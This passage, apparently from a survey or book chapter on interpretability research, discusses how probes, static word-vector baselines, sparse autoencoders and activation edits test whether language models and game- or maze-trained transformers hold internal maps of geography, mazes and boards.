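Researchers can recover a rough map from text without a large language model. In 2009 the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities with latent semantic analysis, which represents words by the texts they occur in. In 2012 Louwerse and Nick Benesh found the layout of Middle-earth encoded in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

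In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) compared the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. To probe the transformers, they put the names of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants into sentences such as "He lives in X". They then ran the same probes on Word2Vec.

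They also introduced a safeguard to this problem, the *control task*, which they took from Hewitt and Liang (2019). They shuffled the coordinates among the cities at random, trained a new probe on the shuffled data and compared the errors:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task).

A probe that only memorises does no better on real coordinates than on shuffled ones, so its error reduction is 0. With a small nonlinear probe, Word2Vec had the highest error reduction for cities at 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the large version of BERT and 0.42 for GPT-2. With a linear probe, large BERT was slightly ahead of Word2Vec, at 0.56 to 0.50. Average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, which is roughly accurate enough to identify the continent but little more.

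Gurnee and Tegmark attribute these weak results to the models' small size, since the largest had 345 million parameters. They did not test word vectors on their much larger dataset. Barenholtz did, using the same places, the same training and test split, and the same kind of probe.

He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name. The R² was 0.50 with GloVe vectors, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText. To see what such a probe might detect, he looked for words whose vectors resemble those of places further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and western ones to words such as "ucla" and "purdue". For some individual words, similarity to a place's name correlated with the place's coordinates at up to 0.45.

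Averaged word vectors have an obvious handicap, because they can't distinguish London in England from London in Ontario. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia *article* its own fixed vector, trained to predict the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. On the 5,984 test places that have such a vector, the results were as follows, with latitude before longitude:

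| Representation | R² | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

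The article vectors have an R² about 0.1 lower than Llama-2-7B's and the same as that of Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open language model. But Pythia's median error is half that of the article vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can offset many good predictions. Pythia's predictions are apparently much closer for most places and badly wrong for a minority, which R² alone does not show.

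### How much of the advantage is a map

The column for correlation within countries shows whether a representation orders places correctly within each country. Barenholtz subtracts each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlates what is left. A predictor that uses only the country scores 0. All the scores are low, and Barenholtz concludes that Llama's advantage comes mostly from assigning places to the right country. When he replaced each of Llama's predictions with the model's average prediction for the place's country, the R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93.

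Barenholtz's further analysis complicates this conclusion. He removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe's R² was close to zero, as expected, since nearly all the variation lies between countries. But its correlation within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, well above the original probe's 0.35 and 0.23 on the same places. The original probe's weights had been fitted mainly to differences between countries, which determined almost all of its score, so it understated how much local geography the activations contain. Most of the within-country correlation remained (0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude) when he also removed whatever the static word vectors could predict. Llama-2-7B therefore carries some geography below the level of countries that averaged word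 vectors do not supply, at least in linear form.

The probe failed with every representation when a whole continent was left out of training. The R² for Llama-2-7B fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe and −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors. When the Americas were left out, the Llama probe misplaced half of the American places by more than 152 degrees of longitude.

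This is a harsh test, though, because without the Americas nearly all the training places lie east of 30° west, and a linear probe has to extrapolate far beyond the longitudes in its training data. Alaska and Siberia are also close together on the globe but have longitudes at opposite ends of the scale. A model that accurately represents where places are on a globe might therefore fail too, so the result is stronger evidence against a map already laid out in degrees than against a map of any kind.

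Barenholtz argues that decoding accuracy and generalisation to new places don't demonstrate that language models have internal models of the world, but he doesn't claim that they lack them. The largest transformer he tested was Llama-2-7B, and bigger ones may do more than coarse sorting. The article vectors also have an unfair advantage. They start from the correct identity of each place, which a transformer has to work out from the name, and they were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the dataset. Links between articles are partly geographic, since an article on a village usually links to its district. He treats these vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations *can* support most of the probe's performance once the place is identified.

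Llama's remaining advantage could come from a richer record of the same word associations or from a different kind of structure. His comparisons can't distinguish between these explanations.

It is also possible that the two explanations overlap. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive a map from word associations mathematically. Let P*ᵢ* be the frequency of a place name in text and P*ᵢⱼ* the frequency with which two names occur near each other. Word-embedding methods approximately store the largest components of a matrix with the entries

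log(P*ᵢⱼ* / P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ*),

which are positive when two names occur together more often than chance would predict. Now assume that this quantity depends only on the distance between the two places. For evenly spaced places on a map that wraps around at its edges, Karkada and colleagues prove that the components are waves. The largest ones vary slowly from one side of the map to the other, and later ones ripple faster.

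A linear probe can add up these waves to approximate a steady slope from west to east, just as a Fourier series approximates a straight line. For a two-dimensional map, the upper limit on the squared error falls with the square root of the number of components, so halving the limit takes about four times as many components.

Real places are not evenly spaced, so the waves for the 48 contiguous US states were computed numerically, using only the distances between the states. The predicted patterns resembled the main components in word vectors, in text-embedding models and inside a large language model.

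If this account is right, a static baseline measures how much of the layout comes from simple co-occurrence, which may be more than zero. A language model that only matches the baseline may still have a map, derived from regularities in how people write about places. Neither Barenholtz's experiments nor Karkada's test whether a model uses such a map.

### A procedure for checking a coordinate probe

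These controls rule out different explanations for a high score, so a study needs several of them.

1. **Start with an untrained network and the raw input**, as for the game boards. Beckmann and colleagues read coordinates from their taxi network with an R² of 0.99, but still got about 0.5 from a copy with random weights. For Llama-2-7B, Barenholtz averaged the input embeddings of each name's tokens, before any layer had processed them, and got 0.53 and 0.60, about the same as static word vectors.

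2. **Run a control task.** Shuffle the coordinates among places and train the probe again. For classification, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the shuffled task is the probe's *selectivity*. When Liétard and colleagues probed whether two countries share a border, it was 0.37 for large BERT and 0.36 for Word2Vec. This control detects memorisation but misses the country problem, because shuffling city by city breaks up the countries too. A stricter version would swap the positions of whole countries. If a model stored only country membership, the probe would fit the scrambled world as well as the real one.

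3. **Probe static vectors of the same places.** Use averaged word vectors, and also vectors for the identified places if they exist. Every representation has to be scored on the same places, since those without an article vector are harder for all of them. On these, Llama-2-7B scores only about 0.70, compared with about 0.90 on the rest.

4. **Match the number of dimensions.** Llama-2-7B supplies 4,096 numbers per place and a word vector only 300, which gives the probe more to work with. Barenholtz reduced Llama's activations to 300 principal components, fitted on the training places alone. The R² fell only from 0.88 to about 0.86, so the extra dimensions do not explain Llama's lead.

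5. **Compare with group averages.** Calculate what a predictor would score if it knew only the country, or only the borough for a city map. Report the correlation within groups as well as the overall R², and repeat it with a probe trained after removing the group information.

6. **Hold out regions of several sizes.** A random split tests only new places in familiar countries. Missing countries surrounded by training data test whether the probe can interpolate, while missing continents at the edge of the coordinate range test whether it can extrapolate, which is much harder. Direction and distance errors are worth reporting separately, since the first can be small while the second is large.

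Barenholtz proposes that studies describe both the size and the kind of a model's advantage over the static baseline. The model might sort more finely by the same associations, or it might have a different kind of structure. He suggests testing with places whose described location differs from what their names and neighbours would imply, such as a fictional Paris in the Andes.

### Whether the model uses the coordinates

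Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence on whether the model uses its representation of location comes from individual neurons. They searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's weights. They found some, which they call *space neurons*, whose activity tracks the location of cities, landmarks and natural features. No one trained these neurons to predict coordinates, so their tracking of location can't be an artefact of training the probe, as the probe's own weights might be.

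To test the role of the space neurons, Gurnee and Tegmark set one neuron at a time to zero in Llama-2-7B and looked for the Wikipedia passages where predictions worsened most. In one of these passages, the model had to predict "Europe" after "making it one of the oldest cities in". Setting one space neuron to zero raised the loss there by 1.68, so the probability of "Europe" fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Setting the other to zero most worsened predictions of climate codes, such as the one for tropical savanna.

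These are the ten worst cases for each neuron, not average effects, and they concern continents and climates, so a neuron for "somewhere in Europe" would have produced the same result. In a more precise test, Gurnee and Tegmark fixed a time neuron at a series of values and observed how the model's predicted decade for a song, film or book changed. They did not run an equivalent test on a space neuron.

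In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and then edited the activations the probe reads. They gave the model prompts in which a city's name was followed by "is located in the country of". They changed the activation at the city's name, midway through the network, in 80 small steps along the gradient of the probe's error. Stepping down the gradient moved the decoded location towards the city's true position, and stepping up moved it away.

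Moving it away cut the model's accuracy at naming the country by 0.50, to nearly zero. Moving it closer raised accuracy by only 0.0018, though this gain was statistically reliable over 100 repetitions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its best, so more accurate coordinates helped little.

Williams cites this experiment as the kind of intervention that could show a model exploiting a structural correspondence, because it makes the model's internal arrangement match the real one more or less closely. But the large effect is hard to interpret, because steps up the gradient can push an activation far outside its normal range. Chen and colleagues found that random changes had no effect, but they report this for a separate classifier trained on the model's last layer, not for the model's own next-word predictions.

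A more specific edit would move a city to a chosen location. Using that classifier, they shifted Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as expected from their locations, but the answer was still Japan.

Even a successful version of this experiment would not show whether the model represents a map or only a list of countries. If the probe's latitude direction is a weighted sum of country directions, moving the activations along it changes the country features, and that alone would change the predicted country. A decisive test would need an output that depends on position within a country, such as which of two French towns is further north.

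Other evidence that models use categories is more direct. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) examines puzzles with a hidden intermediate step, such as going from a city to its country and then to the country's capital. Certain attention heads carry the intermediate answer. Replacing their output with the output from another puzzle, even one that asks for a calling code instead of a capital, can redirect the final answer to match the other puzzle's country. In one set of experiments, the alternative answer became the model's first choice about 60% of the time. The models evidently use the country itself to solve these puzzles, which don't require latitude.

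In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) also ran a first causal test of how a language model processes distance. They gave Gemma 2 2B sentences about 249 British towns, each "located near the city of" or, for example, "located two hundred miles from the city of". They then reran the sentence with the stated distance, replacing some of the model's internal outputs with those from the "near" sentence. The predictions moved most towards those for "near" when they replaced early-layer outputs at the end of the number ("hundred"). This locates where the model processes a stated distance, but it doesn't involve any stored position of the town. De Sabbata and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

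### Geography in newer models

Studies from 2026 extended the probing to newer models, mostly without the full set of controls. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, worked with commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector and don't expose their internal layers. They subtracted the vectors of a few southern places from those of a few northern ones to get a north–south axis without training a probe, and then ranked other famous places along it. With only two pairs of places per axis, the correlation with true position was 0.80 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude in one of Google's models.

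This result avoids the main objection to Gurnee and Tegmark's probe, because an axis built from four places cannot have memorised the position of every country. Barenholtz's objection still applies, since the southern places may share vocabulary and Feuerstein and colleagues report no static baseline. One error suggests that words influence the result. The axis placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because it has replicas around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

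Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, studied relations between places rather than their positions, using questions about whether one British ward is north of, close to or bordering another. They kept one region out of probe training. In most of the Llama and Qwen models they tested, the representations of concepts such as direction and distance carried over to the new region, while the Mistral models did consistently worse. However, models with moderate accuracy on multiple-choice questions often failed to answer both a yes-or-no question and its opposite correctly, for example whether a ward is east of another and whether it is west of it. Supplying the measured distances, and even the threshold for "close", did not help. A model can therefore represent the concept of direction quite generally and still not reliably answer which of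 two wards is further east.

Newer models still seem to represent little of the geography within a single city. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B on locations in Los Angeles and London. They asked each model to describe a location, then scored how similar the description was to the text of a real Airbnb listing there. Before any extra training, two of the three models scored lower than descriptions picked at random. Writing style may explain part of this, since the score is higher for text that sounds like a listing. But when the researchers grouped the models' activations by similarity and plotted the groups on a map of Los Angeles, the groups were scattered almost at random.

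They then trained the models on listings from some parts of each city and tested them on other parts. With coordinates written as text, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.558 on Los Angeles locations from its training data and 0.533 in the withheld regions. With each location given as a continuous code designed to preserve spatial structure, the scores were 0.556 and 0.552, so the drop nearly disappeared. Copying the descriptions of the four nearest training locations scored 0.521. The models could learn a city's layout well enough to do better than copying nearby examples, but how well they generalised depended on whether the input already showed which locations were close together.

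## Finding a maze's passages without choosing the labels first

Every probe described so far needed labels that a researcher had chosen. The wrong labels can hide a representation, as black and white did in Othello, and even good labels reveal only what the researcher thought to look for. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) describes another mismatch, in a transformer trained on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. The network organises its information by the rows, columns and boxes that the rules constrain, whereas an analyst would expect it to record what is in each cell.

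The alternative is to search the activations for recurring directions first and then work out what each one means. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of features. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find and edit a transformer's representation of a maze's passages. They have also measured how much these autoencoders miss on board games, where the correct answers are known.

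### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

*f* = ReLU(W(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = D*f* + *b*

Training sets the matrices W and D and the vectors *b* and *c*. Each column of D is one feature's direction in activation space. The reconstruction *x̂* adds up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The list of strengths usually has several times as many entries as the activation, because a network that uses superposition may store more features than it has dimensions.

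For each activation, the loss is

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises each active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes most features to zero. Neither term uses labels. The columns of D all have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking *f* and enlarging D without changing the reconstruction.

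The penalty makes features weaker than they should be. If an activation lies 3 units along a single column of D, the loss is (3 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 3 − λ/2. The penalty also favours merging facts that tend to occur together. Suppose two facts have directions at right angles and each has a strength of 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ, but a single feature that points diagonally between them incurs only λ√2, or about 1.4λ. This matters for board games because neighbouring discs often share a colour and chess pieces often stand in standard formations.

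Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, compared two remedies for the first problem. A *gated* autoencoder computes separately which features are active and how strong they are. Their own method, *p-annealing*, replaces each *f* in the penalty with *f*ᵖ and lowers *p* from 1 to 0.2 during training. A feature of strength 4 adds four times as much to the penalty as one of strength 1 when *p* = 1, but only about 1.3 times as much when *p* = 0.2, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. The two remedies worked about equally well, though the gated version needs 50% more computation.

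The researcher still has to choose the layer and tokens to study, the number of features and the size of λ, all of which affect the result. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tried autoencoders with 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as many features as a chess network had dimensions, and the largest gave consistently better reconstructions. Someone also has to work out what the features mean afterwards, which usually requires labels.

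### A maze as a list of passages

Mazes are a convenient test because researchers can generate any number of them and write each one as text. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, did this with a list of passages, followed by the start, the goal and the shortest path. Here is a maze of four cells, with each cell named by its row and column:

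| Part of the text | Content |
|---|---|
| Passages | (1,1) ↔ (0,1) ; (0,0) ↔ (0,1) ; (1,0) ↔ (1,1) ; |
| Start | (0,0) |
| Goal | (1,0) |
| Path | (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,0) |

Special markers separate the parts. The passages come in random order, so a passage's place in the list doesn't indicate its location in the maze. Each cell is a single token, and before training nothing about the token for (0,0) indicates that it is next to (0,1). The list contains no passage between (0,0) and (1,0), so there is a wall between them.

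The mazes that matter most here have no loops, and every cell is reachable. Such a maze has one fewer passage than cells, and exactly one route between any two cells. At test time, the network receives everything up to the marker that starts the path, then generates the path one cell at a time, and nothing prevents the path from going through a wall.

### What linear probes found, and why edits failed

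Ivanitskiy and colleagues focused on two networks. The smaller one, "hallway", had 1.2 million parameters and trained only on mazes without forks, where it only had to follow a corridor. The larger one, "jirpy", had 9.6 million parameters and trained on mazes with forks. On new 6×6 mazes with forks, jirpy produced the exact correct path 82.4% of the time and hallway 24.2%. Hallway still reached the goal in 94.5% of these mazes, but only 37.5% of its paths avoided crossing walls.

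They then trained a linear probe for each side of each cell to predict whether it had a wall. The probes used the activation at the marker that opens the path, because this is the last token of the prompt and attention heads can bring information there from the whole maze. Jirpy's probes were most accurate at layer 2, at over 90%. This is well above the baseline but less impressive than it sounds, because marking all the outer walls and no inner ones in a fully connected 6×6 maze without loops would already be right for 65% of the sides.

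Ivanitskiy and colleagues found no clear linear map in hallway. In a poster on the same work, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, they conclude that networks form such a map when they have to solve mazes but not when they only have to follow paths. But hallway was also smaller than jirpy and was trained to predict the whole text rather than only the path, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. In a wider set of networks, some solved mazes well without a map that linear probes could read, though the best networks had one.

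Jirpy's probes improved most during the periods of training when its maze solving improved most. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the map plays a causal role. Successfully editing the maze along the probes' directions would have been stronger evidence, but *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports that attempts to do so failed. In this second study, an overlapping team looked for the passages without starting from probes and also offered an explanation for the failure.

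### Heads that gather each passage at its semicolon

Spies and colleagues trained many transformers and chose the best one for each of two ways of encoding position. Both have six layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and about 19 million parameters. "Stan" uses *learned positions*, so the network learns a vector for each place in the sequence and adds it to the vector of the token there. "Terry" uses *rotary positions*, which only change how attention heads compare two tokens, based on the distance between them, so no position vector enters the residual stream. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%.

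The training mazes were either 5×5 and fully connected or 6×6 and sparsely connected, and all sat on a 7×7 grid. The training data therefore included all 49 cell tokens but no full 7×7 maze.

Each passage takes up four tokens in the text: a cell, an arrow, another cell and a semicolon. The two cells are always one and three tokens before the semicolon. In Stan, three of the eight first-layer attention heads attend from each semicolon to exactly these positions, and in Terry all four first-layer heads do. After these heads run, the activation at the semicolon contains information about both ends of the passage.

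If we colour the cells like a chess board, one of Stan's heads attends mainly to cells of one colour and another attends mainly to cells of the other. The two ends of a passage always have different colours, so together these heads capture both ends, whichever comes first in the text. The third head switches between the two colours. Terry's heads don't divide the cells this clearly, but they attend more to certain colours in certain parts of the maze.

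Stan's pattern does not hold throughout long lists. After about the hundredth token, the heads attend five and seven tokens back, to the two cells of the *previous* passage.

### One feature or two for each passage

Attention patterns show where information goes but not how the network stores it, so Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's residual stream after the first layer. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features, four times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. On average, about 21 features were active at a time for Terry and 28 for Stan. Replacing the activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions left the average prediction error the same to two decimal places.

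To find the features for a particular passage, they first compared mazes with and without it. This sometimes failed because opening a passage can also change the solution path, which changes many other features. They then trained a *decision tree* for each passage. A decision tree classifies examples through a series of yes-or-no tests, here whether a certain feature exceeds a certain strength. Each tree used the features at a semicolon to determine whether the passage just before the semicolon was the one in question, and the features it tested were the relevant ones.

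In Terry, a single feature was enough for each passage, such as feature 250 for the passage between (1,2) and (1,3). In Stan, the trees needed two features, one specific to the passage and another, feature 1422, that was the same for every passage and seemed to mean little more than "semicolon". A second autoencoder trained on Stan produced the same two-part code, so it was not an accident of one training run. Spies and colleagues speculate that the code has two parts because Stan doesn't fully separate its record of the maze from its position vectors.

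They use this code to explain the earlier failure. A linear probe trained on a network with learned positions finds one direction that mixes the specific feature with the general one, so moving an activation along it changes both when only the specific feature should change. This is plausible, but the earlier probes also read a different position, the marker at the end of the prompt, whereas the first-layer heads gather the passages at the semicolons. If later layers look up passages at the semicolons, editing a copy at the end of the prompt would do little even in the right direction.

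The decision trees did use labels, since someone had to specify which passage each tree should detect. But the autoencoder had already fixed the features, so a tree could only select from them, not create a new direction to fit its labels as a probe does.

### Two routes to the same features

The autoencoder and the attention heads provide separate evidence of how the network stores passages, so Spies and colleagues compared the two. For each passage, they calculated the vector that Stan's three heads would output at the semicolon, given the vectors of the two cells and the usual attention to each. They then compared its direction with the autoencoder's direction for the same passage.

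The two agreed very well, but only after the researchers subtracted 0.6 times the general semicolon feature from each passage's feature. They chose 0.6 to maximise the agreement, but they used the same number for every passage, so this choice can't by itself explain why each passage matches its own feature.

A second test, which did not depend on comparing directions, replaced a head's output at the semicolon with its average over 500 examples without the passage, then measured how much the passage's feature changed. The features changed when the replaced heads were the ones expected to write them, and in Stan the effects followed the same chess-board pattern. In Terry the heads also had clear effects, but it was hard to tell which head handled which part of the maze.

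### Opening and closing passages

Spies and colleagues used the features to edit the maze inside the network while leaving the text unchanged. To open a passage, they set its feature to the highest value they had observed for it. They had to do this at every semicolon in the list because a passage that isn't in the text has no semicolon of its own. To close a passage, they set its feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the network then produced the right path for the edited maze, and they counted only mazes that it had solved before the edit. They tested 200 examples for each passage.

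In the four-cell maze, opening the passage between (0,0) and (1,0) should change the answer from a path through all four cells to a single step. This is a demanding test because merely disrupting the network would be unlikely to produce the correct new route.

Opening passages worked better than closing them. In Stan, opening one succeeded in 35% of cases, even though the edit placed a passage's specific feature at semicolons that belonged to other passages. Closing one never succeeded, because Stan can't solve the mazes this test requires even before the features are edited. In a maze without loops, closing a passage on the route leaves no route at all, so the test has to start from a maze with an extra passage, which makes the list of passages longer than any in Stan's training data.

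The evidence that closing a passage is harder than opening one therefore comes from Terry. Spies and colleagues suggest that transformers rely more on signs that a passage is present than on signs that it is absent. Another possibility is that setting one feature to zero doesn't remove the passage completely, because the names of its two cells are still in the prompt and later layers might get the information directly from them.

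Stan can't solve a maze from text alone if it has more passages than the mazes in training. Surprisingly, it can sometimes solve one when the text leaves out the additional passage and an edit supplies it. Stan therefore probably fails because it has no properly trained position vectors for the end of a longer list, rather than because of the extra passage itself. Networks with rotary positions don't have such vectors, and they were the only ones that could solve these larger mazes from text alone.

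Setting every passage's feature to 10 was mostly less effective than setting each feature to its own maximum.

These edits are good evidence that the networks use their passage features to find a path. But the features represent something simpler than an Othello board. Othello-GPT has to work out which discs have flipped, while a maze network receives every passage in the prompt and only has to combine two neighbouring tokens. The difficult part of solving a maze is finding which passages lead to the goal, and the passage features do not show how the network does that.

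### How much of a known board an autoencoder recovers

An autoencoder that finds features for a maze's passages may still miss other information in the activations. Board games allow a stricter evaluation, because supervised probes have already shown that the whole board is in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders each for Othello-GPT and a chess network, using the residual stream after the sixth layer. They used only activations from just before White's moves, so that "white" and "mine" meant the same thing.

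They treated each feature as a detector that is on when its strength exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and they devised two scores. *Coverage* measures whether single features correspond to single facts. For each fact, such as "white knight on f3", it takes the best F1 score of any one feature, and then averages over all the facts. *Reconstruction* measures whether the features together determine the board. It first selects the features that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a given fact, using 1,000 games. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that a fact holds whenever any of its selected features is on, and calculates the F1 score for the whole board, leaving out empty squares. These are the best results:

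| Score | Autoencoder, random weights | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders recover most of the board without labels, and almost none of it from a network with random weights. But their coverage is only about half that of a linear probe. Reconstruction can be high despite low coverage because several features can together represent one fact. Suppose one feature is on in half of the positions with a knight on f3, another is on in the other half, and neither is on otherwise. Each has an F1 score of 0.67, so coverage for this fact is 0.67. Together they detect the knight every time, so reconstruction is perfect. A feature that responds to a knight on f3 only in a common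 formation behaves this way.

Some features detect things that a square-by-square probe would miss. One chess feature is on when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces are. Another identifies moves that block a diagonal check and leave the blocking piece pinned. The two scores based on the contents of squares ignore such features, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which facts researchers choose to include.

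They also found that the usual label-free measures of quality can be misleading. Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on the standard scores, which measure how few features are active and how well the network still predicts moves from the reconstructions. But the larger autoencoders recovered more of the board, a difference that appeared only in the scores based on known facts.

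An earlier Othello experiment, in 2024, used a much smaller autoencoder, with 1,024 features, and a less accurate network that predicted illegal moves 5% of the time. Of 180 facts that linear probes could detect well, only 9 had a good single-feature detector. A feature counted as good if, at least 90% of the time, it was stronger in a position where the fact holds than in one where it doesn't. All nine facts were about whether a square was empty, which depends only on whether the square's token has occurred. Changing the autoencoder's weights and the layer raised the number to 33. One of the other features was strongest when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, a kind of combination that the penalty on active features encourages.

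Davis and colleagues compared the two methods on a 12-layer chess network. Ordinary linear probes identified the contents of a square with up to 95% accuracy, and probes trained on autoencoder features with up to 88%. A probe on the network's input vectors was 78% accurate, and the autoencoder-based probes did no better than that in the first five layers.

The difference was larger when Davis and colleagues used the two kinds of probe to delete a piece from the network's internal representation of the board. After an edit based on an ordinary probe, 88% of the probability went to moves that were legal without that piece, compared with 41% after an autoencoder-based edit. They report these figures as success rates, but the autoencoder-based edits barely worked. The share was also 41% without any edit, because the network already gives some probability to moves by other pieces.

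Davis and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards features that are convenient for reconstruction whether or not they match pieces and squares. The penalty seems to have made such a match impossible. By their own figures, the autoencoders averaged about 14 active features per activation, and no layer averaged more than about 20. A chessboard holds more pieces than that for much of a game, so there can't be one active feature for each piece.

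This may also explain why the method worked well on mazes. At a semicolon, the network has just received one passage, and only one passage feature needs to be on. In a board game, a single activation has to represent dozens of discs or pieces, many of which often occur together. The maze edits also switched only one feature on or off, whereas Davis and colleagues combined many features into a single direction.

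*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to autoencoders. It argues from Othello-GPT that they separate the network's features more cleanly than linear probes, which mainly find whatever helps with classification. The two views are easier to reconcile because the methods have different uses. A probe is better for reading or editing a known fact, while an autoencoder can suggest facts that nobody thought to look for, such as the threatened queen, and a researcher can then test them with a probe.

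### Comparing networks with each other

Researchers can also test whether different networks learn the same representation, without using features. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. If both models represent the same board, an accurate linear map should exist.

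The method comes from research on translation, where a map between the word vectors of two languages can match words with the same meaning. In the supervised version, the map is trained on pairs of activations from the same move of the same game, using 1,000 games. The unsupervised version starts without pairs. A second network is trained to distinguish mapped activations from real ones, while the map is trained to make this as difficult as possible. The map is then refined using the pairs that match best.

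The score is the average cosine similarity between mapped and actual activations, which is 100% when they point in the same direction. Yuan and Søgaard report scores from 69% to 97% for seven pairs of models. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes provided, because it doesn't depend on a classifier that might pick up accidental correlations.

But the comparison never checks the activations against an actual board. Two models could have similar activations because both record the move number, the last few moves or which squares tend to follow one another. Some of the results also make it doubtful that the score measures knowledge of the board. The models compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games Bart and Mistral both chose an illegal move about a third of the time. Yet their similarity was 97% with the unsupervised method. It was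 only 79% with the supervised method, even though that method was given the matching pairs of activations. With the full set of random games, all seven models made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, so comparing those versions would be a better test of whether accurate models converge on the same representation of the board.

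## Editing the board inside the model and watching its moves

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its record of the board, Li and colleagues changed its record of one square while it was running and left the input alone. They then checked whether its predictions switched to the moves that are legal on the altered board. Researchers have since made the same kind of edit to models' records of chess positions, maze passages and a taxi's position in Manhattan.

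### One edit, from board to error count

After the moves C5, C6 and D6, White can play only C4 or E6. Suppose we want the network to treat the black disc on D5 as white.

1. Run the three moves through the network up to a chosen layer.
2. Change the activation at the last move until a probe reads D5 as white, which is "mine" because White is about to move. Leave the activations at the earlier moves alone.
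3. Let the remaining layers run, usually repeating the edit after each one, and record the probability of every move.
4. Work out from the rules which moves would be legal if D5 were white. These are B5, C4, D3, D7, E6 and F5.
5. Compare the network's predictions with this list.

For the comparison, Li and colleagues take as many of the network's top predictions as there are legal moves on the altered board, here six. They add the number of illegal moves among these predictions to the number of legal moves missing from them. If the top six were B4, B5, C4, D3, D7 and E6, the total would be two, because B4 is illegal and F5 is missing. Without an edit, nearly all the probability goes to C4 and E6, and moves with tiny probabilities fill the other four places. If all four were illegal, the total would be eight, because four legal moves would also be missing.

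Both lists have the same length, so every wrong move displaces a right one and adds two errors. Li and colleagues averaged 0.12 errors per edit in one test, so at least 94% of those edits produced exactly the right list.

This count has two weaknesses. The researcher supplies the number of moves, so the count doesn't test whether the network would get that number right, and it ignores how much probability each move receives. Lee and colleagues avoid the first weakness by counting every move with a probability above 1% as a prediction. Under their rule, the unedited network in the example would make four errors, one for each missing move.

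### Choosing a direction

Li and colleagues edited the activation with the same kind of optimisation that trains a probe. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation *x* in small steps:

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂L/∂*x*.

L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. Each step moves the probe's reading a little closer to the altered board. Since one activation holds all 64 squares, the researchers also tried adding a penalty for changing the other 63. The average number of errors varied between 0.19 and 0.77 across penalty strengths, with no clear benefit from the penalty.

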